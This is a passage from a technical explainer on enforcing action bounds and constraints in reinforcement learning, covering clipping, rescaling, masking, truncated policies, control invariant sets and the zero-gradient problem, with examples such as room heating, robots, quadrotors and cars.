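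Here a_prev is the previous command, and R is the smaller of the joint's rate limit and the remaining distance to the end of its range. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1. The previous command serves as an anchor that moves with the state, so it never falls outside the bounds.

With tight limits, this method had the highest average return in all eight combinations of four robots and two algorithms. On a four-legged robot, it scored 3,112 against 1,998 for clipping when trained with SAC, and 4,260 against 2,917 with TD3. On a one-legged hopping robot trained with TD3, it scored 3,312 against 3,256, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. In a more detailed simulation of a humanoid on rough ground, 49% of its test runs ended in a fall, compared with 70% for clipping. Using tanh as the squashing function instead of the fraction lowered the four-legged robot's score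 under SAC to 2,719.

These results favor rescaling where the bounds apply at every step. In the room, however, the bounds have no effect most of the time, and clipping has the advantage of not changing what the actor's output means.

### Several actions that share a limit

Separate bounds on each action cannot express a limit on a combination of actions. Suppose two motors share a power supply, so that |a₁| + |a₂| must not exceed 1. The allowed actions form a diamond inside the square of all actions.

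The counterpart of clipping here is to project the proposal onto the closest allowed point, which is (0.7, 0.3) for a proposal of (0.8, 0.4). Finding this point generally means solving an optimization problem at every step. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) also tests α-projection, which takes less computation. It moves a forbidden proposal toward the center of the allowed set until it reaches the edge, giving (0.67, 0.33) in the example.

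*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) instead extends action masking, common for finite lists of actions, to continuous actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* had already done this by linear rescaling for cases where each action dimension has its own range. The new methods handle convex sets (shapes without dents or holes).

The **ray mask** draws a line from the center of the allowed set through the proposal and shrinks the proposal along it. If c is the center, the executed action is

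a = c + (d_allowed/d_all)(x − c)

where d_allowed and d_all are the distances along that line from the center to the edge of the allowed set and to the edge of the full action space. The proposal (0.8, 0.4) lies 80% of the way to the edge of the square, so the executed action lies 80% of the way to the edge of the diamond, at (0.53, 0.27). α-projection leaves allowed proposals alone, but the ray mask moves almost every proposal, and no two of them end up at the same point.

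The **generator mask** works for zonotopes, shapes built by adding up line segments. A zonotope consists of a center c and a list of vectors called generators. Every point in it is the center plus each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. The actor outputs these multipliers, and the executed action is

a = c + Gx

where the columns of G are the generators. The diamond has the generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so an output of (0.8, 0.4) gives the action (0.6, 0.2). The shape can change from state to state, but the number of generators must stay the same because it fixes the size of the network's output. If there are more generators than actions, several outputs lead to the same action.

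The **distributional mask** sets the policy's probability to zero outside the allowed set and scales up the rest. This gives the multidimensional version of the truncated Gaussian, which has no simple sampling formula. Stolz and colleagues instead start from a point in the set, take N³ random steps within it for N actions, and use the final point as the sample.

For a single range, the generator mask is identical to linear rescaling. Stolz and colleagues describe the ray mask as equivalent too, but their printed formula matches linear rescaling only if the range is centered within the normal limits. With a range of −1 to 0.5, an output of 0 becomes −0.1 under the ray formula and −0.25 under linear rescaling. Both masks require the output to lie within its normal limits, so a program that samples from an ordinary Gaussian must clip or squash the sample first.

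#### The four tasks

Stolz and colleagues trained agents with PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten runs per method.

- In Seeker, a point moves across a plane toward a goal while a round obstacle blocks the direct path. The allowed actions are those that cannot cause a collision. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and a collision costs 100.
- The 2D quadrotor has to hover at a target using two thrusts. Their sum lifts it and their difference turns it. The allowed actions keep it within a set of states from which it can always recover.
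- The 3D quadrotor has a similar task and rule, with four actions.
- Walker2D is a two-legged robot with six joints. The squares of its six actions may add up to at most 1, which imitates a battery with limited power. This limit is the same in every state.

They compared the masks with standard PPO, which could choose any action, and with an agent whose forbidden actions were replaced with random allowed ones. The table gives the average returns after training.

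| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Standard PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

On the quadrotors, random replacement did about as well as the masks, so the benefit there seems to come from excluding bad actions, regardless of the method. On the other two tasks, the masks did much better than replacement. The paper suggests, based on the first three tasks, that masking works better than replacement when the allowed set is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit that pattern, since it has the smallest allowed set and the largest gap between the two methods.

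These results also differ from those in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so the ranking evidently depends on the task. In that paper, replacement performed best on average across five algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor.

The score of standard PPO on Walker2D is misleading. Episodes ended as soon as the agent exceeded the power limit, which more than 92% of all possible actions do, so the agent hardly had a chance to learn. Without the limit, standard PPO reached 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions were within the limit. The ray mask therefore enforced a strict limit with only a slightly lower reward. The scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask and 703 for the generator mask, so it is uncertain which of the two masks scores higher.

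A single range per action would not have worked for the 2D quadrotor. When the authors tried to fit one inside the allowed set, their optimization often found no solution.

### Correcting the truncated policy

The distributional mask of 2024 contains a shortcut. The probability of an action under a truncated policy is its original probability divided by Z, the share of the original distribution that lies in the allowed set. In logarithms,

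log π_trunc(a) = log π(a) − log Z

Z changes whenever training shifts the policy, but the 2024 method treats it as a constant. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) shows that this can ruin learning.

Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the highest allowed action is 0.5. The truncated policy then picks 0.43 on average. If it tries 0.45 and the result is better than expected, training should raise the Gaussian's mean, because 0.45 is above the truncated policy's average. With the shortcut, training lowers the mean, because 0.45 is below 0.9. The shortcut also overstates how random the policy is, which matters for SAC because it rewards randomness.

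For separate ranges, the 2026 paper calculates Z and the randomness exactly. For other convex sets, it applies the same exact formulas to a box that approximates the set. One version uses the largest box that fits inside the set, another uses the smallest box that contains it, and a third takes a weighted average of the two results. To draw an action, the program samples from the ordinary Gaussian up to 100 times and takes the first allowed result. If no sample is allowed, it switches to the slower random steps. The paper also gives a way to differentiate through those steps, which makes the method usable with SAC.

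They checked the approximations on 6,000 random examples with two to six actions. The weighted average had the smallest typical error in every dimension, and the outer box had the largest when there were more than two actions. They then trained agents on the 2D quadrotor and on two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker with several obstacles, using ten runs per method.

With the shortcut, both PPO and SAC struggled on the two-dimensional Seeker and failed on the three-dimensional one. The corrected versions learned, and the outer box often did best despite its larger error. The authors suspect that very small values of Z cause numerical problems, which the outer box avoids by overestimating Z. On the quadrotor, the exact formulas for ranges gave the best result with PPO and tied for the best with SAC. The shortcut did slightly better than the corrections only for PPO on the quadrotor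 with the full convex set.

The failures are more severe than the 2024 study would suggest, in which the shortcut performed competitively on three tasks. The reason may be that the 2024 study tuned the training settings for each mask separately, while the 2026 study tuned them for ordinary PPO and SAC and then kept them. All the agents in the 2026 benchmarks use truncated policies, so it remains open whether the corrected version is better than clipping, rescaling or the other masks.

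Once trained, a truncated policy normally executes its most probable action. For a Gaussian truncated to a range, this is the original mean if it lies within the range and the nearest bound if it doesn't. Clipping the mean gives the same action, so the two methods differ only in how the agent explores and learns.

### Cost, shape of the allowed set and compatible algorithms

| Method | Allowed set | Work per action | Algorithms |
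|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | One range per action | Two comparisons | TD3, SAC, PPO |
| Linear rescaling | One range per action | One line of arithmetic | TD3, SAC, PPO |
| Rescaling with an anchor | One range per action that always contains the anchor | One line of arithmetic | TD3, SAC, PPO |
| Closest-point projection | Convex set | An optimization problem | TD3, SAC |
| Ray mask | Convex set with a known center and edge | Finding the edge, a small optimization problem for zonotopes | Tested with PPO, possible with TD3 |
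| Generator mask | Zonotope with a fixed number of generators | One matrix multiplication | Tested with PPO, possible with TD3 |
| Truncated policy | One range per action, a convex set or several separate sets | Little for ranges, otherwise repeated sampling and approximation | PPO, SAC |

For a single action such as heating power, all of these methods add negligible computing time. With several coupled actions, computing time can determine which method to use. On Walker2D, a training run took 0.35 hours with standard PPO, 0.56 with the generator mask, 0.96 with the ray mask and about 60 with the 2024 distributional mask, which is why Stolz and colleagues left the distributional mask out. On Seeker, the masks took 16 to 36 times as long as standard PPO, mainly because the program had to compute a new set of safe actions at every step.

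More elaborate methods do not reliably perform better. Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots and found that SAC with plain projection, treated as part of the environment, was among the top three under most constraints. Adding α-projection or a smooth radial mapping to SAC increased running time by 140 to 150%. The radial mapping also did much worse than plain projection on one task with a simulated arm, scoring −2.3 compared with 18.2, and the authors could not explain why.

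A mapping's compatibility with an algorithm depends on whether the algorithm needs the probability of the executed action. TD3 doesn't need it, so it works with any mapping. SAC and PPO need it if the mapping is part of the policy. This is a problem for closest-point projection, which sends whole regions of proposed actions to a single point. If the mapping is part of the environment, SAC and PPO need only the probability of the proposed action, so any mapping works. For the ray mask, Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO's training formula is the same whether the mask is part of the policy or the environment.

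Most of these methods assume that the allowed actions form one connected set. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right has two separate ranges of allowed steering angles. Clipping could move the proposed angle to the nearer range, but a tiny change in the proposal might then send the car to the other side. With a truncated policy, the program can pick a range at random, in proportion to the probability the policy gives it, and then draw an action from that range. The 2026 paper derives the formulas for this case but does not test them in training.

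## What action bounds guarantee, and what a wrong rule costs

A controller can obey its action bounds at every step and still let the system leave its operating limits, as when the sun warms a room whose heating is already off. Over three winter days, three trained agents with bounds in the study by Di Natale and colleagues accumulated between 0.65 and 2.23 degree-hours of comfort violations, compared with 1.28 for an agent without bounds. (One degree-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour.)

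Safety violations also occur in games when a rule limits every action. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each action that an agent proposes with the closest one that a fixed rule permits. When the trained agent was tested in the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, more than twice as long as with the next best method. Violations presumably still occurred because permitted actions can add up to a bad outcome.

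### What a guarantee on the state requires

A control invariant set is a set of states in which a controller can keep the system forever. From every state in the set, at least one available action leads to a state in the set for any disturbance within an assumed range. If the set lies inside the operating limits and the system starts in it, bounds that allow only such actions will keep the system within those limits.

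Suppose a room's temperature T changes by u + w every 15 minutes. The controller sets u, while the sun and weather determine w, which is always between −0.1 and 0.2 °C. If the controller can heat or cool by up to 0.3 °C per step, the range from 21 to 24 °C is a control invariant set. At 24 °C, full cooling leads to at most 24 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 23.9 °C, and at 21 °C, full heating leads to at least 21 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 21.2 °C. To keep the room from exceeding 24 °C, the controller must choose u ≤ 23.8 − T. This bound begins to restrict heating at 23.5 °C, and at 23.9 °C it requires at least 0.1 °C of cooling.

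If the room has only a radiator, u cannot be negative, and one sunny step takes the room from 24 to 24.2 °C. Starting at a lower temperature only delays this. If the sun can shine for any number of steps, this room has no control invariant set below 24 °C, and no choice of margins will create one. The engineer would have to add cooling or blinds, or justify a milder assumption about the sun. (A real room loses more heat as it gets warmer, so its temperature would level off, but not necessarily below the limit.)

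In systems with momentum, a state can be within the limits even though no action can prevent a later violation. For example, suppose a cart is heading for a wall. Each second it can raise its speed by 1 m/s, lower it by 1 m/s or keep it, and it then travels at the new speed for one second. If it is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, braking takes it to 2 m at 3 m/s, then to 0 m at 2 m/s, and then into the wall. A check that covers only the next step would allow the first two of these steps.

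A program can find such states by pruning:

1. It deletes every state in which all actions lead straight into the wall, such as 0 m at 2 m/s.
2. It deletes every state in which all actions lead into the wall or to a deleted state. This removes 2 m at 3 m/s, and in the next round 5 m at 4 m/s.
3. It repeats step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states form the largest control invariant set. A cart moving at 4 m/s is in this set only if it is at least 6 m from the wall. At 10 m and 4 m/s, the cart may brake or keep its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating would leave it 5 m from the wall when it needs 10 m to stop.

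A control invariant set is also useful without action bounds. In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) used one to train an agent for a simulated chemical reactor. During training, the set helps define the reward, starting states and reset conditions. In operation, the program retrains the agent whenever the state is outside the set, and a backup table derived from the set keeps the reactor stable. The agent needed far less training data with the set than without it.

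### The assumptions behind two guarantees

The highway speed bound of De Cooman and colleagues relies on the agent reacting instantly and both cars braking equally hard. In the earlier example with a 60 m gap, the two cars stop 10 m apart. If the agent's car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop instead of 90 m and hits the car ahead.

When two cars brake at different rates, checking only the present and final gaps can also miss a collision. Suppose the agent's car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, and a car 10 m ahead brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. Their stopping distances imply a final gap of 3.75 m, but the cars would collide after about 1.4 seconds.

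Another weakness is that the bound limits the speed the agent requests, and the car's actual speed takes time to follow. If the agent is driving at 30 m/s and a car traveling at 20 m/s cuts in 20 m ahead, the highest speed the agent can request drops to 22.4 m/s at once. But the agent's car is still going too fast to stop in time if the other car brakes hard. The agents with bounds never crashed in the simulator, but the other cars there follow fixed driving rules and may never cut in that closely. For the lunar lander, De Cooman and colleagues found that their bounds made crashes much rarer, but they note that ruling crashes out would require tighter bounds.

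*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) computes the allowed actions for a simulated aircraft cruising at 2,500 m/s and an altitude of 35 km. The agent chooses among 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Hard limits apply to air pressure, structural load, heating and Mach number. The program divides the possible flight states into roughly 10,000 boxes and calculates where each action leads from one representative state per box. It then deletes boxes until every remaining box has an action that respects the hard limits and leads to a remaining box. The agent may use only such actions. Its value updates also consider only these actions, so the value estimates don't include rewards from actions it cannot take.

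This guarantee applies to the boxes and not strictly to the aircraft, because two states in the same box can respond differently to an action and the program checks only one of them. The calculation also treats the flight model as exact, and Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty to future work. The training procedure includes a reset for when the aircraft breaks a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee were complete. In the one flight that the paper plots, the aircraft starts with its flight-path angle outside the target range, recovers and breaks no hard limit, but a single flight is weak evidence for a claim about all flights.

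### Building the limits into the action space

Pruning is impractical when the state has many variables. A robot arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so dividing each variable into ten intervals would give 100 trillion boxes. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) introduces ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), a method that avoids the boxes. The engineer writes the limits as equations, and the agent chooses only among movements that keep the equations true.

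Take a joint whose position q must not exceed 1. ATACOM introduces an extra number μ, called a slack variable, and replaces the limit with

q − 1 + μ²/2 = 0

Since μ² is never negative, any q that satisfies this equation is at most 1. To keep the equation true over time, the rates of change of q and μ must satisfy

dq/dt + μ · dμ/dt = 0

In the simplest version, the agent picks a number α. The slack μ then changes at the rate −α, and the joint moves at the speed αμ. The slack is 1 at q = 0.5, 0.2 at q = 0.98 and 0 at q = 1, so the same α moves the joint more slowly as it approaches the limit and not at all at the limit. With several joints and limits, the program uses linear algebra to find the permitted directions, and Liu and colleagues rescale them so that the agent can use each joint's full acceleration.

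A moving joint cannot stop instantly, so when the agent controls acceleration, ATACOM also caps the joint's speed toward its limit in proportion to the remaining distance. If the factor is 2 per second, a joint 0.1 radians from its limit may approach it at no more than 0.2 radians per second. A joint that has passed its limit must move back.

Liu and colleagues tested five algorithms, including TD3, SAC and PPO, on a point moving around a circle and on simulated robot arms playing air hockey. All five learned the tasks with small constraint violations, which occur because the controller acts at intervals and the robot drifts slightly off the constraint equations in between. A correction term pulls it back. The method needs smooth limits that depend only on quantities the agent controls directly, and either an accurate model of the robot or a good tracking controller. The simulation provided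 a perfect model, so a real arm could do worse.

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) explains a further limitation. ATACOM enforces limits at each step, but it cannot guarantee long-term safety when other things move independently. In the article's example, prey avoids each predator individually until the group traps it. Sunshine in the room is also outside the controller's influence, although, unlike the predators, it does not act strategically.

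### When a rule forbids too much

If the best policy already obeys a rule, bounds based on that rule do not lower the best achievable return. Otherwise they lower it, and more training cannot recover the loss.

In the pendulum experiment by De Cooman and colleagues, the rule worked but slightly lowered the final return. The agent had to swing the pendulum up while the bounds pushed it away from the right-hand side. Agents trained without the bounds used both sides about equally, while those trained with them used the right side only to gain momentum at the bottom, or to leave it when an episode started there. The return fell because the quickest way up from some starting positions is on the right. De Cooman and colleagues expected the lower return, since the bounds make the task harder. They also had to leave some room for swinging, because stricter bounds would have made the task impossible.

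The designers in that experiment knew what they were giving up, but when a rule is mistaken, hard bounds also hide the mistake. No forbidden action reaches the system, so the replay buffer contains no example of one that worked well. The critic can only extrapolate the value of those actions from nearby permitted ones.

A designer can reduce this risk by treating the expert's advice as the center of a range. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* defines a mask that allows every action within a distance M of the expert's suggestion h(s):

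|h(s) − a| ≤ M

If the expert suggests ordering 40 units and M is 10, the agent can order between 30 and 50. If ordering 55 units would be better, the agent will never find that out because it can't try it. When M is 0, the agent can only copy the expert. The paper finds that masks based on rules of thumb can greatly improve a policy, but overly restrictive ones make it worse.

Rules can also contradict each other, so requiring every action to satisfy two masks may leave no action available. The paper's alternative is to rank the masks and apply the lower-ranked one only in states where the higher-ranked one forbids nothing.

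### Allowed ranges with a gap between them

Limiting actions to a single interval can be too restrictive even when the rule is right. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, an interval that covers both safe ranges of steering angles would also include angles that hit the obstacle, while one that covers only the left range would rule out passing on the right. De Cooman and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method.

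Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, compares ways to handle several ranges. In the test task, an agent crosses a map in steps of fixed length and chooses a direction each time, while obstacles block some of the directions. These are three of the methods:

- **Joining the ranges.** The program removes the gaps, rescales the actor's output to the combined length and then puts the gaps back. If the allowed directions are −90° to −20° and 30° to 90°, their combined length is 130°. An output in the middle lies 65° from the start, which gives −25°. A slightly higher output can jump across the gap to the other side of the obstacle.
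- **One proposal per range.** The actor runs once for each range and proposes an action within it. The critic then estimates the value of each proposal, and the agent takes the best one. Grams calls this method MPS-TD3. It works with any number of ranges.
- **A list of directions.** The agent estimates the value of nine fixed directions with a deep Q-network (DQN), a network that outputs one value per action. The program removes the blocked directions and takes the best of the rest.

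The results depended heavily on whether the agents had trained with obstacles. When agents trained on an empty map were tested with several obstacles, only those with the DQN did well. MPS-TD3 reached the goal in 5.8% of episodes, and PPO with projection to the nearest allowed direction in 48.8%. Grams suggests that the DQN has an advantage because it doesn't have to learn how its outputs are rescaled.

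When trained with four moving obstacles, MPS-TD3 reached the goal in almost all episodes by the end of training. Joining the ranges worked about as well, so using the critic to choose one had no clear benefit in this task. If the bounds change after training, the agent will probably need retraining, at least if it uses rescaling.

### Rules that training can override

Di Natale and colleagues enforce their rules at all times. They contrast this with *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020), a method that lets the policy override the expert and was designed for knowledge that is imprecise or partly wrong.

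KoGuN uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Under one of its rules for balancing a pole on a cart, if the pole leans to one side and its tip is moving that way, the cart should move that way too. If the first condition is true to a degree of 0.8 and the second to 0.5, the rule has a strength of 0.5, the lower of the two. Each condition and each rule has a weight, which starts at 1 and changes during training. If the weight of this rule falls to 0.4, its strength drops to 0.2.

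A second network takes the rules' recommendation p and outputs a corrected recommendation p′ that depends on the state. The policy mixes the two:

w₁p + w₂p′, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rules' share w₁ falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.1 during training. If the rules output 0 and the second network outputs 1, the mixture is 0.3 at the start and 0.9 at the end. A bad rule therefore has little influence on the final policy, but even a good rule never fully determines the action.

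Zhang and colleagues tested KoGuN with PPO on four simulated tasks, including pole balancing and the lunar lander. It needed far fewer updates to learn than PPO alone, even where the rules by themselves performed poorly. The advantage was especially clear when the agent received its accumulated reward only every 50, 100 or 250 steps, because the rules kept episodes going long enough for it to receive some reward. On pole balancing, the agent learned faster with adjustable rule weights than with fixed ones. Failure in these simulations does no harm, so it is easy to let the agent overrule the expert.

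Research since 2025 has applied similar ideas to action masks. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) multiplies the probability of every action that a teacher does not recommend by a factor below 1, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a factor of 0.1, an agent that would have chosen such actions half the time chooses them about 9% of the time. The factor rises to 1 during training, at which point the teacher no longer has any influence.

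Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to select actions that suit the current goal in a survival game. Because the model can be wrong, the program readmits each excluded action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 40% of training, rises back to 1 by the 80% mark and stays there. The exclusions therefore have no effect in the last fifth of training. They also have almost no effect at the start, so this schedule would not protect a real room from an untrained agent.

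Another option is to improve the mask instead of fading it out. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logical rules stay fixed, but the program learns from the agent's experience how they apply in each state. As the masks improve, the agent takes fewer forbidden actions and gathers more useful experience, which improves the masks further.

Di Natale and colleagues suggest loosening their method by reducing the actor-loss penalty λ after the early phase of training. This would penalize actions outside the allowed range less, but the program would still clip every action, so the agent could never try what the rule forbids. To allow those actions, the engineer would also have to widen the margins, for example by raising n from 0.25 to 1 °C as training proceeds. The room could then overheat more before the heating has to stop.

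## How the learner gets a training signal when its action is overridden

Clipping keeps a bad proposal from reaching the heating system, but the learner then can't tell how bad the proposal was. If the highest allowed action is 0.5, proposals of 0.6 and 1 both become 0.5, so they warm the room equally and earn the same reward. The learner gets no sign from the outcome that a lower proposal would have been better.

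### Why the gradient disappears

Training changes each weight θ in the actor according to its effect on the estimated return Q. When clipping stands between the proposal π and the executed action a, the chain rule splits this effect into three factors:

dQ/dθ = (dQ/da) · (da/dπ) · (dπ/dθ)

The first factor is the critic's slope at the executed action. The second is the change in the executed action per unit change in the proposal, and the third is the change in the proposal per unit change in the weight. When the proposal is between the bounds, the executed action moves with it, so da/dπ = 1. When the proposal is outside the bounds, the executed action stays at the bound, so da/dπ = 0 and the product is zero whatever the critic's slope. The bounds add no term because they depend on the state and not on the actor's weights.

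Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) call this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They expect it to be worst early in training, when the network's proposals can lie far outside the allowed set. In one of their tests, an agent had to distribute 150 bikes among five stations, and its last layer projected every proposal onto the nearest valid distribution. The critic had a clear gradient at the projected actions, but the gradient was mostly close to zero once it was traced back through the projection, and the agent learned almost nothing.

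Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying cause action aliasing, meaning that several forbidden proposals become the same executed action and so have identical outcomes. With one action variable, every proposal beyond a bound is executed as that bound. With several, the learner usually loses only part of the training signal. In the earlier example of two motors that share a power supply, the proposals (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5) both become (0.7, 0.3). Moving the proposal directly away from the edge of the allowed set changes nothing, but moving it parallel to the edge still changes the executed action. At a corner, where two limits apply at once, moving the proposal in either direction may leave the executed action unchanged.

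Aliasing does damage only when a better action lies inside the bound. At 24.375 °C with the narrow margins, the rule permits 75% of full power (an action of 0.5), but the best choice is probably to turn the heating off. An actor that proposes 0.8 in this state repeatedly executes 0.5. With exploration noise of standard deviation 0.1, it would try an action below 0.5 only about once in 740 steps.

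Closest-point projection can cause aliasing, which one-to-one mappings such as linear rescaling generally avoid. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this projection can eliminate the gradient and stall training indefinitely.

### A penalty on the gap

The actor-loss penalty that Di Natale and colleagues combine with clipping restores a training signal. With it, the actor's loss is

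loss = −Q(s, π(s)) + (λ/2)(π(s) − a)²

By the chain rule, the penalty contributes the following to the gradient:

λ(π − a)(dπ/dθ − da/dθ)

Between the bounds, the executed action changes with the proposed one, so the two derivatives cancel and the penalty has no effect. Outside the bounds, where the action is clipped, da/dθ is zero, which leaves λ(π − a) · dπ/dθ. The penalty therefore pulls the proposed action back toward the bound, in proportion to the gap between them.

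If the critic's slope favors more heating, it pulls the other way. The proposal stops moving when the two forces are equal, which happens at a distance of

π − a = (critic's slope)/λ

beyond the bound. If the slope is 5, the proposal settles 0.05 beyond the bound for λ = 100, the value Di Natale and colleagues use, and 0.5 beyond it for λ = 10. With an upper bound of 0.5, these proposals are 0.55 and 1. (The calculation treats the slope as constant and looks at one state at a time. In a network, the same weights also serve other states, so the real balance will be less exact.)

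The heating system executes 0.5 whether the actor proposes 0.55 or 1, but how far the proposal exceeds the bound affects what the agent can still learn. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, an actor that proposes 0.55 tries an action below the bound 31% of the time. An actor that proposes 1 almost never does, so it collects almost no evidence about lower settings.

A large λ also makes the rule effective from the first training batches. In the earlier example with a gap of 1.4, λ = 100 produces a pull of 140, so even a critic slope of 5 in the wrong direction would hardly matter. An untrained critic's slopes are close to meaningless anyway, so at this stage the actor mostly learns to reproduce the rule.

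Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) had already used the term in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, together with a projection layer that gradients can pass through. The layer finds the nearest sequence of control actions that an approximate building model predicts will keep the temperature within limits. Their controller used 4% less energy than the best earlier RL agent they compared it with, and it mostly kept the temperature in range except when the heating reached its power limit.

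Di Natale and colleagues dropped the projection layer to save computing time and kept only the penalty. Chen and colleagues had found in an ablation test that gradients through the layer help learning, but their layer handles several coupled actions, so the gradient parallel to the edge of the allowed region survives. A room with one heating action has no such direction. When that action is outside its bounds, the gradient through a projection layer would be zero, so leaving the layer out loses no training signal.

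### Critic values without data

Di Natale and colleagues use a loss that evaluates the critic at the proposed action, Q(s, π(s)), even when the system executed a different one. The actor therefore receives a gradient from the critic outside the bounds, even without the penalty. But this gradient comes from a region without data, because the replay buffer contains only executed actions.

At 25 °C with the wide margins, for example, every stored winter action is −1. A single point does not determine a slope, so the critic's estimate for an action of 0.4 has to come from data on cooler rooms, where heating may well have helped. Kasaura and colleagues point out that the value of a forbidden action is not well defined in this arrangement, since the agent can never take it. Lin and colleagues blame the same mismatch for slow learning in a small version of the bike-sharing problem, where the critics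 of two baseline agents learned from valid actions while the actors mostly used the critics' slopes at invalid ones.

The penalty limits how far a false slope pushes the proposal beyond the bound, but it does not correct the slope. With λ = 100, a false slope of 5 moves the proposal only 0.05 beyond the bound, but a false slope of 50 would move it 0.5.

Errors can also spread through the critic's training target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). Suppose the next state s′ is an overheated room in which the actor proposes 0.4 and the rule allows only −1. If the target uses the unclipped 0.4 and the critic overestimates its value, the action that overheated the room looks better than it was. In their equations, Di Natale and colleagues take the highest value over the next actions and do not mention clipping them.

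Newer methods include this step. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* stores both the proposed and the executed action, trains the critic on the executed one, and passes the next proposal through the safety filter before computing the target. It also adds a penalty on unsafe proposals to the actor's loss, similar to the one in the room study. An engineer using state-dependent action bounds could do the same with one extra clipping operation.

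*SAFTER* (2026) also filters the next action, and it uses the critic's slope at the executed action, where the critic has data. The gradient then passes back through the projection, which removes the part perpendicular to the boundary. For comparison, the paper includes a variant that keeps this part, as if da/dπ were 1. In the room, this variant would give the actor a well-founded slope when its proposal is outside the bounds. But if the slope at the bound pointed toward more heating, the proposal would keep moving outward with nothing to stop it, so a penalty would still be useful.

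### Stored actions and the pull inside the bounds

The penalty's derivation assumes that the executed action changes with the actor's weights as long as the proposal is within the bounds. However, the printed formula sums over states and actions from the replay buffer, and a stored action stays fixed when the weights change. If a program uses the stored action, the two derivatives no longer cancel, and the penalty contributes to the actor's gradient in every state.

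Suppose a room is at 22 °C, where the bounds allow every action. The actor proposed 0 when it collected the data, and the critic's value estimate now rises with more heating, at a slope of 5. With λ = 100, the actor can move only 0.05 from the average stored action before the penalty stops it. As new data replace the old, the average shifts and the actor can move further, but more slowly than it would without the penalty.

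Exploration noise adds to the problem by making individual updates erratic. A stored action that differs from the old proposal by 0.1 exerts a pull of 10, twice the critic's slope in this example. These pulls cancel on average because the noise is positive as often as it is negative.

Researchers sometimes want this effect, as in offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try anything new. Keeping the actor close to the recorded actions protects it from false critic values. But a room agent should explore freely inside the comfort band, and there the effect unintentionally limits its exploration.

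The remedy is to recompute the target at every update from the actor's current proposal, without noise:

target = clip(π(s), a_min(s), a_max(s))

The target is the actor's proposal, without noise, clipped to the bounds, and the program treats it as a constant. If the proposal is within the bounds, the target equals the proposal and the penalty does not pull on it. If the proposal is outside, the target is the bound it crossed. Leaving out the noise matters when the proposal is close to a bound. If the actor proposes 0.45, the noise adds 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.5, the system executes 0.5. A penalty based on the executed action would then pull the proposal up toward the bound, even though 0.45 was already allowed.

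The equations do not show which version Di Natale and colleagues ran. The difference could both help and hurt their results, since a pull toward stored actions would stabilize the actor but slow its progress inside the band. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check this line of the code first.

### Overriding in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the override as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays the same. The replay buffer stores proposed actions, and the critic estimates the return of proposing an action, regardless of what the system then executes. If the override is part of the policy, the buffer stores executed actions, the critic estimates returns only for those, and the actor's gradient is backpropagated through the projection.

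In the room agents, the critic learns from executed actions, as in the policy version, but the actor learns from the critic's gradient at the proposed action, as in the environment version.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two pure versions have the same optimal values. In both, a state leads to a proposed action, the projection turns the proposal into an executed action, and the executed action leads to the next state and reward. The versions differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. Because the projection leaves allowed actions unchanged, the agent can propose any of them directly, so both versions can reach the same returns.

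For some algorithms, such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), both versions make even the same training updates if they start with the same weights and use the same data. A2C samples its actions from a learned distribution, and its critic estimates the value of states instead of actions. Since the critic doesn't take actions as input, it doesn't matter whether the buffer holds the proposed action or the executed one.

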